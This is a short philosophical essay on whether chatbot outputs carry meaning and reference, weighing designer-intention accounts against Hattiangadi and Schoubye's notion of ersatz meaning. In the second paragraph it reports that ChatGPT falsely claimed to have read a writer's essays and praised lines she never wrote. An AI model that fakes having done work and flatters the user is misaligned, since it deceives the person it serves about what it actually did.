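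*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests that a model's outputs get their meaning from its designers' intentions. This account works well for a railway sign that displays delays automatically, because somebody decided what each message would mean. It works less well for a chatbot because, as Stone and Stojnić point out, no designer decided what "that" should refer to in a particular reply.

Stone and Stojnić also note that critics who call a chatbot's statements false must accept that those statements mean something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It falsely claimed to have read them and praised lines she had never written. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that Guinzburg supplied the meaning herself, by treating the text as if a competent speaker had produced it. They call this ersatz meaning and accept that people can gain knowledge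 from it. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, the reader sensibly takes "bat" to mean the animal and learns something true.

With that concession, the argument no longer limits what a model can do. Tests can measure a model's ability to resolve "he" as people would, and its score would be no lower if the model itself did not refer to David.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that writes the same sentences as English speakers but means something entirely different by them. A model trained on that community's text would have the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on English speakers' text. They take this as evidence that models do not respond to meaning. But if the community's sentences were true as often as ours, its members would find the model just as useful as we do.
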